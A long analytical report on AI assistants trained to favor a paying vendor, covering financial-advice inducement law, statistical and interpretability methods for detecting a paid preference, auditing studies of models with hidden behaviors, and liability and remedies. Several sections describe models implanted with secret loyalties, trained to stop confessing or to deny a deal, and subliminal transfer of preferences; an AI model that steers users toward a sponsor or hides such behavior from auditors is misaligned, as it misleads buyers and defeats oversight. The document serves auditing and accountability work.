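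Other advisers can accept an inducement only if it improves the quality of the service and doesn't interfere with their duty to act in the client's best interest. They must disclose the payment and its amount before they provide the service. A bank might justify a commission from fund companies by offering advice on a wide range of funds at many local branches. Under the detailed rules, a payment is unacceptable if it makes the service "biased or distorted". A payment whose only purpose is to make a model recommend one fund more often seems very unlikely to pass that test. MiFID II would therefore prohibit the deal in case A even if every client knew about it, whereas the EU's rule on paid search ranking bans only undisclosed payment.

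The European Commission tried to tighten these limits in its Retail Investment Strategy of May 2023. It considered a general ban on inducements but proposed one only for sales without advice, such as when a customer picks a fund on a trading app. Banks and several governments opposed even that, arguing that people with modest savings would lose access to advice if they had to pay for it directly. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the ban in their negotiating positions.

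In December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed to let inducements continue under a stricter test. Firms would have to show that a payment brings the client a tangible benefit and present its cost separately from other charges. Member states could still impose national bans, as the Netherlands did in 2014. The agreement changes little for paid preferences, because a payment that biases the advice already fails the existing test. The dropped ban would have mattered more for an assistant in a trading app that helps customers find funds without formally advising them.

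### Why the duties stop short of accounting software

Besides disclosure, these duties require the adviser or broker to have a sound reason for the recommendation. That gives a client some protection even after learning about the payment, which matters if labels work as poorly as they did in the eBook experiment. The firm must also look for conflicts itself, so the shopkeeper doesn't have to guess that fund X might have paid. A firm that never asked where its model's preferences came from can't easily claim it didn't know about a conflict.

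These duties don't apply when the shopkeeper asks about accounting software, because each law covers only certain kinds of product. The Advisers Act and Regulation Best Interest cover securities, MiFID II covers financial instruments, and the CFPB's guidance covered consumer financial products. Accounting software is none of these, even though a bad choice could cost the shop more than a slightly expensive fund. If the shopkeeper asked a licensed adviser's assistant about both the fund and the software in one conversation, they would have a right to loyal advice only about the fund.

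The law singles out finance partly for historical reasons. Congress passed the Advisers Act in response to abuses that it linked to the 1929 crash. There are also practical reasons. Savings can be a large part of a family's wealth, and it may take decades to discover that a fund is bad. A shopkeeper usually notices bad accounting software within a few months, although switching may be expensive by then.

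Fiduciary duties also exist outside finance, and agency law is the most promising source of one for the shopkeeper. An agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and can't secretly accept a benefit from the other side of a deal. If the shopkeeper hired a consultant to choose and buy the software, and the consultant took a hidden commission from the vendor of X, the shopkeeper would have a strong claim. An assistant that only answers a question is harder to treat as an agent, because it recommends a product without acting for anyone.

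The argument is stronger if the assistant compares the programs, signs the shop up and pays with the shop's card. But a model can't owe a duty, so a court would still have to find that the developer or deployer agreed to act as the shopkeeper's agent, which the terms of service may well deny. Some scholars and legislators would avoid that dispute by imposing a duty of loyalty on every assistant's provider, whatever the product.

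## How could an investigator prove that a preference was paid for?

A disclosure law does little good if nobody can discover hidden payments. The shopkeeper reads the same words whether the vendor of X paid for the training (case A) or the model learned to favor X from ordinary web text (case D). To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to prove that the model favors X, that particular training caused the preference, and that the vendor's money was the reason for that training. Anyone with an account can test whether the model favors X. Identifying the training responsible usually requires the developer's own models and data, and linking that training to a payment requires documents or a witness.

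### Testing for a lean

The simplest test is to ask the shopkeeper's question many times and count how often the assistant recommends X. A single answer is weak evidence because the model's word choice is partly random. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) therefore defines a "Brand Recommendation Probability", measured over repeated requests.

A high count might only mean that X is good software. To rule that out, an investigator can write descriptions of five accounting programs and randomly assign five brand names to them, including X, with a new assignment and a new order for each request. Over many requests, X's name appears on the best description about as often as on the worst. If the names had no effect, the model would pick X about 20% of the time.

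The investigator sends 1,000 such requests to the audited model and to a reference model that nobody is thought to have paid. The reference model picks X in 20% of its answers and the audited model in 26%. Some of that gap could be luck, and the standard error shows how much luck to expect:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The gap of 0.06 is about 3.2 standard errors. If the two models really picked X equally often, a gap this large would appear about once in 700 tests.

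Smaller leans take many more answers to detect. The number needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a lean that exists. A 6-point lean takes about 770 answers per model, but a 2-point lean, from 20% to 22%, takes about 6,500. A vendor might well pay for those 2 points, which would mean 20,000 extra recommendations for every million shopkeepers who ask.

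The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the investigator wrote only 100 questions and asked each one ten times, the ten answers to each question would resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the result falls from 3.2 standard errors to 2.3. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) deal with this problem in *The Popular Get More Popular* by treating each question, rather than each answer, as the sampled unit.

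### Which model counts as normal?

A gap of 3.2 standard errors shows that the two models differ. That difference is evidence of a deal only if the reference model behaves as the audited model would have without the deal, and a developer can dispute any choice of reference model.

The 20% that a name-blind model would score can't replace the reference model, because real models respond to brand names even when nobody has paid. *Incumbent Advantage* tested three commercial models on lists of identical products, with one real brand among nine invented ones. A name-blind model would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but the commercial models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

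Monaco and colleagues found a similar effect with real product pages. They gave four models a question and five pages to rank, and changed the brand name on only one page. That page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI systems, without changing the facts, made almost no difference. So if X is an established brand, the developer can say that its name alone explains the assistant's preference.

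Models from other companies are a more realistic comparison, but they also favor some brands. In a separate test, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three AI search services to questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy. The services cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The bias was present with web search switched off and remained when it was switched on.

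Suppose five models whose developers weren't paid to favor product X recommend it in 14%, 17%, 20%, 24% and 29% of their answers, and the audited model recommends it in 26%. That is significantly above the median of 20%, but within the range of the unpaid models. Collecting another 10,000 answers from each model would make all six figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which of them is normal.

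The investigator could partly answer the argument that the assistant recommends X because X is famous. Monaco and colleagues measure a brand's popularity by how often people search Google for its name, and estimate how much its share of mentions rises with each tenfold increase in searches. If the assistant recommended X far more often than other accounting brands with as many searches, fame would be a poor explanation. The developer could still say that X is better software or has clearer documentation online.

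Even with a perfect reference model, a test that screens many vendors can flag mostly vendors that haven't paid. If 10 of 1,000 vendors have paid, a test that flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the rest would flag 8 vendors that paid and about 50 that didn't. Only about 14% of the flagged vendors would have a deal. A lean toward a vendor therefore can't prove payment, but it is a good reason to ask the developer questions. A bank choosing a model to license (case E) could run the same test before it signs.

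The best reference is the same model just before the suspected training. Usually only the developer has a copy.

### Tracing the lean to training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If X's share rises from 20% to 26% between two checkpoints, and the only change in between was fine-tuning on the vendor's examples, it is fairly clear that the fine-tuning caused the rise. In practice, one update may combine many changes. The most convincing test would be to repeat the training without the vendor's material, much as researchers retrained an ad-grading model without half of one retailer's examples. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a developer under investigation is unlikely to volunteer to do it.

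Comparing checkpoints can also reveal a change that the investigator didn't know to look for. In the toy model from the first section, the five training examples raised X's score by about 1.4 and lowered Y's by about 0.9. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) searches for such shifts by running the original and the fine-tuned model over the same ordinary web text. It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears in those lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else.

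In models with deliberately implanted biases, this method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases in a single pass. A brand name should be a good target because it is a specific word. But if the training raised X's score only in answers about accounting software, random web text might rarely reveal the change. The method requires both models' scores for every token, which an ordinary user of an assistant can't see, but it doesn't require access to the weights.

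*Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the few strongest patterns in the difference, which tend to correspond to newly learned behavior. The investigator doesn't need the training data but does need both sets of weights, so the developer must either have published them or hand them over. The method detected specific trigger phrases very well, but a general tendency to prefer one vendor may be harder to recognize.

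### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Marks and colleagues (2025) set up an auditing game in which teams had to uncover 52 biases, already known to the researchers, in a reward model, which scores answers during training. According to Kocher and colleagues, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. A developer that gives answers a bonus for naming a particular vendor builds the same kind of bias into its reward.

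In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then interrogated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of plain text that the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity did worse than this tool, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

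The result depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the secret. Some models learned it from 40,000 documents describing the behavior, and the best tool exposed the secret in more than 80% of these models. Others learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The tools helped much less with these models, and most of the benefit disappeared when a model had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A model with a paid preference would probably resemble the second group, because a developer would naturally train the preference with example answers.

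These success rates may understate what an investigator could do about X. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and wasn't told what to look for. An investigator with a complaint about X can test X directly. The agent reliably identified self-promotion through ordinary chat, which is encouraging for case C, where the developer favors its own product. But finding a behavior doesn't explain why a developer put it there.

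### What the training data can hide

An investigator with access to the training data could search it for X. Thousands of bookkeeping answers that recommend X, in a folder named after the vendor, would be excellent evidence. Finding nothing would prove much less, because Parikh found that preference training changed which brands models picked even though the data barely mentioned those brands.

A model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes picked up the obsession. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models.

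By analogy, a developer might prompt one model to love a vendor's product, have it write thousands of answers about unrelated subjects, and train the assistant on those answers. A search of the training data for the brand name would find nothing. The experiment involved favorite animals, though, and it isn't known whether a preference among accounting programs would carry over as well. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers that retrain all the weights may not see the effect.

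A reward bonus doesn't show up in the example answers either. To find one, the investigator would have to read the code that calculates the reward and the instructions given to the people or models that judge the answers. The investigator would also have to read the instructions that produced the training data, because in the cat experiment the word "cats" appears only there.

### Why a denial is weak evidence

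The easiest way to investigate is to ask the assistant whether anybody paid for its recommendation. In *AuditBench*, many models at first readily admitted their hidden behavior. The researchers then collected the conversations in which a model confessed, had another model remove the confessions from the replies, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Afterward the models confessed far less often, especially when the training also penalized the original confessions.

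A developer that wanted to hide a deal could also train its model to deny it. Suppose a model trained this way denies the deal 95% of the time, and a model always denies a deal when there isn't one. One denial should then lower by only 5% an investigator's odds that there was a deal.

A model's denial that a preference was paid for may be worthless even if the developer never trained the model to deny it. The models in *AuditBench* disclosed their own behavior, which their training had shown them. Training examples that praise a vendor needn't mention a contract, so the model may have no information about the payment. An admission is also weak evidence without support, because language models sometimes make things up, but it could help the investigator decide which vendor's contracts to ask for.

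### Narrow preferences and changing models

A developer could limit the preference to certain questions. Suppose the toy model recommends X 69% of the time to users who mention a small shop, and still 20% of the time to everyone else, the same as before training. If one test question in 20 mentions a small shop, X's overall share rises by only about 2.5 points, and an investigator would need about 4,400 answers per model to detect the increase. An investigator who asked only about small shops would need a few dozen at most. But the condition could be anything, such as a country, a type of business or a sign that the user is wealthy. The vendor's marketing plan would be a good guide to which conditions to test.

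Investigators can use two methods from 2026 to look for hidden behavior without knowing what triggers it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second, publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless text. The copy learns the ordinary behavior but gets no examples of the hidden behavior, so any remaining differences between the two models point to it. The method detected censorship limited to certain topics, which is similar to a preference limited to certain topics. However, a preference for the vendor in ordinary business advice may be common enough to appear in the harmless text, in which case the copy would learn it too.

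*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method. Fine-tuning a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behavior, even when the examples don't closely resemble it. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and according to the paper, researchers still need to compare it with other auditing methods. Neither method is much use to an investigator who can only chat with the assistant.

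By the time an investigator hears about the shopkeeper's answer, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it, a problem Parikh ran into with GPT-4o. Nobody can test the old version again unless the developer has kept it.

Regular testing can provide evidence by linking a rise in a vendor's share to a particular update. Suppose a consumer group asks the same questions every month, and X's share rises from 20% to 26% with the June release while similar vendors gain 1 point on average. That leaves about 5 points unexplained. If the developer signed a contract with the vendor in April, it would need to explain the rise. Testers would need to save each answer with the model's version and settings, including whether web search was on. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, Gemini searched the web in only 44% of the answers where it could have, so a change in X's share might come from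 how often the assistant searches rather than from its weights.

### How the Practice Fusion case linked money to software

US prosecutors have already proved that a company paid to influence the advice software gave. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made medical-records software that also showed doctors alerts during a patient's visit, suggesting what they might do. On January 27, 2020, the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations into alerts that drug companies had paid for.

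Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement papers called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X" (Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe*, 2020).

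Three facts in the criminal case tied the money to the design of the alert. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by saying that the extra prescriptions would give the drug company a good return on its investment. That sales forecast suggests a commercial purpose, because a medical department paying for an alert to improve treatment would have had little need for one.

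None of these facts appears on a doctor's screen, but budgets, emails and sales presentations tend to record them. The Justice Department did not announce which records it relied on or how the investigation began, but it required Practice Fusion to publish documents online about its conduct. The company admitted the opioid scheme in an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met the government's conditions. An outside organization would have to approve any future sponsored alert.

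The civil settlement also covered 13 other alert deals, which remained allegations. The government said that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes wrote the text. An investigator can read an alert's written rules, such as which patients trigger it. A model trained to favor X has no such rules, so the records of how the developer trained it matter even more.

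This case was also legally easier than one about accounting software would be, because a federal statute makes it a crime to take kickbacks for steering purchases that government health programs pay for. Prosecutors could focus on the purpose of the payment, without working out which prescriptions the alert had caused. No such statute covers the shopkeeper's software, but some civil rules also depend on the purpose of the payment, such as the EU's ban on undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results. Under those rules, a contract to "increase recommendations of X" could help a regulator more than any number of test answers.

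A deal like case A would probably produce plenty of records. The vendor can't see what it is buying, so it would want evidence of delivery before paying the next invoice. The developer might send it a report showing that X's share of recommendations had gone from 20% to 26%. That report would compare the assistant with the right reference model, which an outside investigator struggles to do. The training team would also have needed instructions, and the finance team would have recorded the payment.

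The documents would be more ambiguous in case B, where the vendor funds or supplies training data. A contract for a "data partnership" might have no terms about recommendations. The investigator would look for signs that both sides cared about them, such as a draft contract with a target for X's share of recommendations, or a complaint from the vendor that the assistant still favored Y. In case C there may be no contract, and the best evidence might be an email to the team that trains the model from the team that sells X.

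### How investigators could get the records

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand before it sues and without first proving a violation. The demand requires a company to produce documents, answer written questions or provide a witness. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. For case A, the FTC would want the contract, the messages about it, the reward code, the training data and the checkpoints from before and after the deal. Developers regard much of this as their most valuable secrets, so they would probably dispute how FTC staff could examine it.

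In the European Union, a 2017 regulation gives national consumer authorities similar powers to demand documents and data. They can also inspect a company's premises, buy products under a cover identity, and test products or take them apart. These powers suit an investigation of an assistant quite well, since an official could pose as someone looking for a family budgeting app.

A shopkeeper who sued privately in the United States would normally get the developer's records only after a judge had found the claim plausible. A name-swap test could help most before that ruling. A 6-point lean doesn't prove payment, but together with a suspicious date or a former employee's account it might persuade a judge to let the case continue.

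The vendor has records too, and its employees may be less careful than the developer's. Vendors that turned the offer down may also have records. A developer selling preferences would presumably approach several accounting companies, and the makers of Y and Z would have a copy of the sales pitch and a good reason to complain.

Employees who want to report a deal have some protection. US law lets them disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer when reporting a suspected violation, and a 2019 EU directive protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of consumer law. Financial rewards are available only in some cases. The SEC pays people whose tips lead to large penalties, so an engineer who reported a deal to favor investment fund X might receive a large reward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can sue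 on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The FTC has no comparable reward program, and a shopkeeper's purchase of accounting software doesn't involve federal money, so an engineer who reported a deal to favor that software would risk a career with no prospect of a reward.

### Would the evaluators inside AI labs notice?

In late 2026, some outside evaluators began to get the access needed to trace a preference. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), say these organizations may see checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment.

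Their published assignments concern safety. The assessment behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was about AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". Neither description mentions paid recommendations.

Evaluations that look for models working against their developers could also miss a paid preference. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that subvert the controls on them, and OpenAI's terms refer to models that might "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A model that recommends X under a contract is doing what its developer intended, so it could pass that assessment while misleading shopkeepers who ask it what to buy.

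Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closer, because Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Manipulation could include steering customers toward a sponsor. But the pilot lasts six weeks and examines the quality of those tests, and OpenAI decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

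An evaluator might still discover a deal by accident. METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can examine checkpoints and the answers produced in training. A bonus for naming a particular accounting program would look odd there. The public is less certain to hear about it, since OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the evaluators' reports, and a contract with a vendor is confidential. Under Apollo Research's terms, however, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would see them even if the public didn't.

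## Who would be liable, and what could a regulator order?

If an investigator finds the contract between the vendor of X and the developer, other companies may also have had a part in the answer the shopkeeper received, such as a contractor that wrote training examples or a bank that licensed the model. In the United States and the European Union, a company can break consumer law without meaning to, but what it knew often matters more when a regulator or court decides what it has to pay.

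### From the vendor to the shopkeeper

The vendor in case A paid for the preference, so it can't plausibly claim ignorance. It might argue that the developer wrote the answers and should have disclosed the deal. A federal appeals court considered a similar division of roles in 2016, in the FTC's case against LeadClick. LeadClick managed a network of online marketers, some of whom promoted a weight-loss product on fake news sites. The court said that a company is liable if it knows of a deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it. A vendor that can make disclosure a condition of the contract arguably has that authority.

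In the EU, the UCPD should apply to the vendor, even if the vendor never saw the answer, because it is the trader whose product the answer promotes. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require brands to ensure that the influencers they pay follow the rules, but an assistant probably isn't an influencer.

A separate data supplier is harder to hold liable. A contractor took part in the scheme if it knowingly wrote thousands of answers praising X on behalf of X's vendor, but not if it just sold a general set of bookkeeping examples. The FTC can also accuse a company of giving others the means to deceive, as it did in 2024 with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency set aside its Rytr order in December 2025, so it seems unlikely to pursue a supplier merely because someone could misuse its data. The UCPD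 covers dealings with consumers, and a contractor that only delivers a file of examples to the developer arguably doesn't deal with consumers.

The developer is the easiest company to hold responsible in case A, because it sold the preference, trained the model and did not disclose the preference. In case B, the developer may not have realized that the vendor's data would make the model favor X, but a regulator could still order it to stop misleading people.

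For the deployer in case E, the closest precedent involves Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain that used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the technology before using it or asked either supplier whether anyone had. The FTC treated this carelessness as an unfair practice, so it didn't have to show that Rite Aid knew the matches were wrong.

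By that reasoning, a deployer could be liable if it never tested its assistant's recommendations or asked whether anyone had paid to influence them. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and being steered to second-best accounting software is much less harmful than being falsely accused of theft. Rite Aid also settled, so no court ruled on that reasoning. And because the FTC can't use Section 5 against a bank, the case is a better fit for a deployer such as an online office-supply store.

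A deployer can't claim it didn't know about the bias once someone has told it, for example if the maker of Y sends it convincing test results. It may not be able to blame its software either. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over scam stock ads on Facebook, and Meta said that automated tools had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta couldn't claim it "had no idea what was going on" just because it had given the job to a program. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) criticizes the judge for not addressing when a machine "knows" something.

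A company can also build a product on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download. If the developer had sold a preference for X, the company would be in the bank's position but with less protection, because it has no negotiated contract in which to demand a promise that nobody had paid for such a preference. The EU's AI Act also exempts most free, open models from the duty to give such companies documentation about the training data. The company can still test the weights as much as it likes, but if it finds the preference and leaves it in, it is no longer innocent. The original developer could still be liable, but it can't correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

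### Could Section 230 protect the developer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A website therefore usually isn't liable for what its users post. The protection doesn't cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A developer could argue that its assistant only recombines what other people have written. The Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when a chatbot produces false information that didn't exist anywhere before. That point is weaker here because plenty of web pages may say that X suits small shops. But the shopkeeper's complaint is that the developer hid its own contract, and no website is responsible for that. In LeadClick, the appeals court refused to apply Section 230 partly because the FTC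 was suing over the company's own deception.

The *Bouck* case also suggests that a Section 230 defense would fail. Investors alleged that a Meta advertising tool had expanded scammers' messages into new text and images. In March 2026 the judge held that Section 230 doesn't protect that degree of participation. On the same day, the judge accepted the defense in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scammers' ads. An assistant that recommends X does more than Meta allegedly did, since the vendor may not have written any of the answer.

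The judge still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case in June, because a federal statute blocks many state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. That statute could also block a class action over fund X, but not one over accounting software.

Most commentators doubt that Section 230 covers what a model writes. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason. Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) noted that the chatbot company Character.AI hadn't raised Section 230 as a defense in a pending lawsuit.

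Google didn't rely on Section 230 either in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware case about chatbots that allegedly invented crimes by the activist Robby Starbuck. In July, the judge rejected all three of Google's arguments for dismissing the suit. The law firm Crowell & Moring is more cautious in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), and says courts have yet to decide whether Section 230 protects generative AI products that evaluate or transform content.

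The bank in case E may have a better claim to Section 230 protection than the developer, because another company's model wrote the answer. That claim would be weaker if the bank had written a system prompt about software or presented the assistant as its own adviser. Reason also raises the possibility that a court would treat the chatbot as a separate speaker, which might leave nobody to sue.

Even a successful defense may now take longer. On August 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued. Techdirt argues that this destroys the law's main benefit, ending weak cases early. A developer might therefore have to hand over its records before winning.

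EU law has a similar protection for services that host other people's content. But in 2026 a Munich court barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. Techdirt reported that the court considered the overviews Google's own content. The injunction is temporary, but the same reasoning would make the shopkeeper's answer the developer's own content.

### Orders, refunds and penalties in the United States

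The FTC could order the developer to disclose its deals and stop misrepresenting how its assistant chooses products, much as it did with LendEDU's rankings. Getting money is harder because the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets courts forbid a practice but not award refunds. That ruling reversed an order for $1.27 billion in refunds and surrendered profits in a case about deceptive payday loans, as Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) recounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), Section 13(b) had been the FTC's primary way of getting money for first-time violations.

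The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but it must first win an administrative order against the company, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A deployer that didn't know about the deal would probably owe nothing.

| What the FTC wants | What it needs | Available for a first violation in case A? |
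|---|---|---|
| An order to stop and disclose | Proof of a deceptive or unfair practice | Yes |
| Refunds under Section 19 | An administrative order, then proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct | Perhaps, after years |
| Refunds or penalties for breaking an FTC rule | A rule that covers the conduct and, for penalties, knowledge | Probably not |
| Penalties after a formal notice | An earlier contested decision against the same practice, and actual knowledge of it | Only if the developer had received such a notice |
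| Penalties for breaking an order | An existing order against the company | No |

The first developer to take payment for training an assistant to favor a vendor might therefore keep the money and receive only an order not to do it again. It could also agree to pay in a settlement, as LendEDU did, but the FTC has had less leverage to demand this since the *AMG* ruling. Case C may be more expensive for the developer if the assistant and X have different brands, because the FTC's 2024 rule on reviews could then apply.

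### State law and private suits

State consumer protection laws partly fill this gap. Attorneys general can often seek refunds and penalties for a first violation, and some are already considering what remedies to seek in chatbot cases. Their offices took part in discussions behind the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide based on nearly 100 past remedies. Many state laws also allow private suits, which Section 5 does not. Some of these laws cover only purchases for personal or household use, so they would not protect the shopkeeper.

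Buyers who can sue usually have to show that the deception caused them a loss. In the toy example, the training caused 49 of the 69 recommendations of X, or 71%, so any one of those 69 shopkeepers could say that the training probably caused their recommendation. If the training had raised X's share only from 20% to 26%, it would have caused 6 of every 26 recommendations, or 23%. No individual buyer could then show that the training was the likely cause, because that requires the training to have more than doubled X's share.

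The buyers could reply that the hidden payment misled all of them, including those who would have heard about X anyway. They could also claim unjust enrichment, which is based on the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out for privacy cases in *The Deletion Remedy*. The fee the vendor paid is a definite sum, so a court wouldn't have to work out which buyers the training had steered. The makers of Y and Z might sue for lost sales under federal false-advertising law.

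Starbuck's defamation suit against Google suggests that a private suit could get started on weak evidence. Starbuck claims that Google engineered a bias into its AI, and he cites the chatbot's own statements as evidence. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge wouldn't rule out at this stage that the system could "review and understand its own programming". Delaware courts let a claim proceed if success is conceivable, which is a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require. So an assistant's statement that a vendor had paid might be enough to get a Delaware plaintiff access to the developer's files, though it would prove little at trial.

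### Fines and collective actions in the EU

Under the UCPD, courts and authorities can require a trader to support its factual claims with evidence, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't. "Nobody can pay to influence our answers" is a factual claim, though "I would choose X" hardly is. A developer that had published the first statement might have to produce its contracts and training records to defend it. If the developer had made no such claim, the authority would still have to prove the payment.

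National law sets the fines. When authorities from several countries act together against a cross-border infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Such cases can be slow. *Modernising consumer protection enforcement in the EU*, from the European consumer organization BEUC, says authorities often have tight budgets and few staff. Online violations can be invisible, and authorities sometimes respond only years later.

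On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a new regulation on consumer protection cooperation, COM(2026) 1120, together with the Digital Fairness Act. Under the proposed cooperation regulation, the Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €2 billion of it in the affected countries, a national maximum of 4% of turnover in those countries would be €80 million, while the Commission could impose €600 million. The Commission could enforce only rules that apply directly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this the main reason for replacing the UCPD with a regulation.

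Since 2023, approved consumer organizations have also been able to bring collective actions across the EU. They can get an order stopping a practice without proving that anyone lost money. Compensation depends more on national law, and a court may again ask which families chose budgeting app X because of the training. These actions cover only consumers, so the shopkeeper couldn't join one over accounting software.

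### Should the developer have to delete the model?

An order to stop selling preferences could leave the trained model in use. Since 2019, the FTC has sometimes made companies destroy models as well as data. Its settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on users' pictures, required the company to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data. According to Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to comply and later reported that it had. The Rite Aid order also required the chain to tell third parties to delete the algorithms they had built with its images.

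No court has ruled on the FTC's power to order the deletion of a model. Wilf-Townsend thinks this power survives *AMG*, because deletion involves no payment and prevents future use of the model. Margot Kaminski suggests in Jotwell that the FTC may have turned to deletion partly to replace the refunds it had lost.

Deleting a large assistant would often be far out of proportion to the violation, because almost none of its value comes from a few thousand answers praising X. Everalbum's models, by contrast, probably got much of their value from the users' pictures. Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording covers a whole model, however little of its data was unlawful. He wants courts to weigh the company's guilt, the hardship on each side and the alternatives. The developer in case A is plainly guilty, but so many people use the model for other things that a judge would probably look for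 a narrower remedy.

The training data in case A may also be lawful, since the developer's offense was hiding why it used them. Kaminski describes Christina Lee's distinction between deletion orders that take away the benefit of illegal data and those that work like product recalls, removing something harmful from the market. Recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to refunds and a halt to sales. A paid preference fits the recall model better, and a regulator would naturally start with a repair. Lee also warns that deletion can hurt innocent companies that build on a model while barely affecting the wrongdoer. In case E, the bank would lose its assistant, but the vendor would lose only future recommendations.

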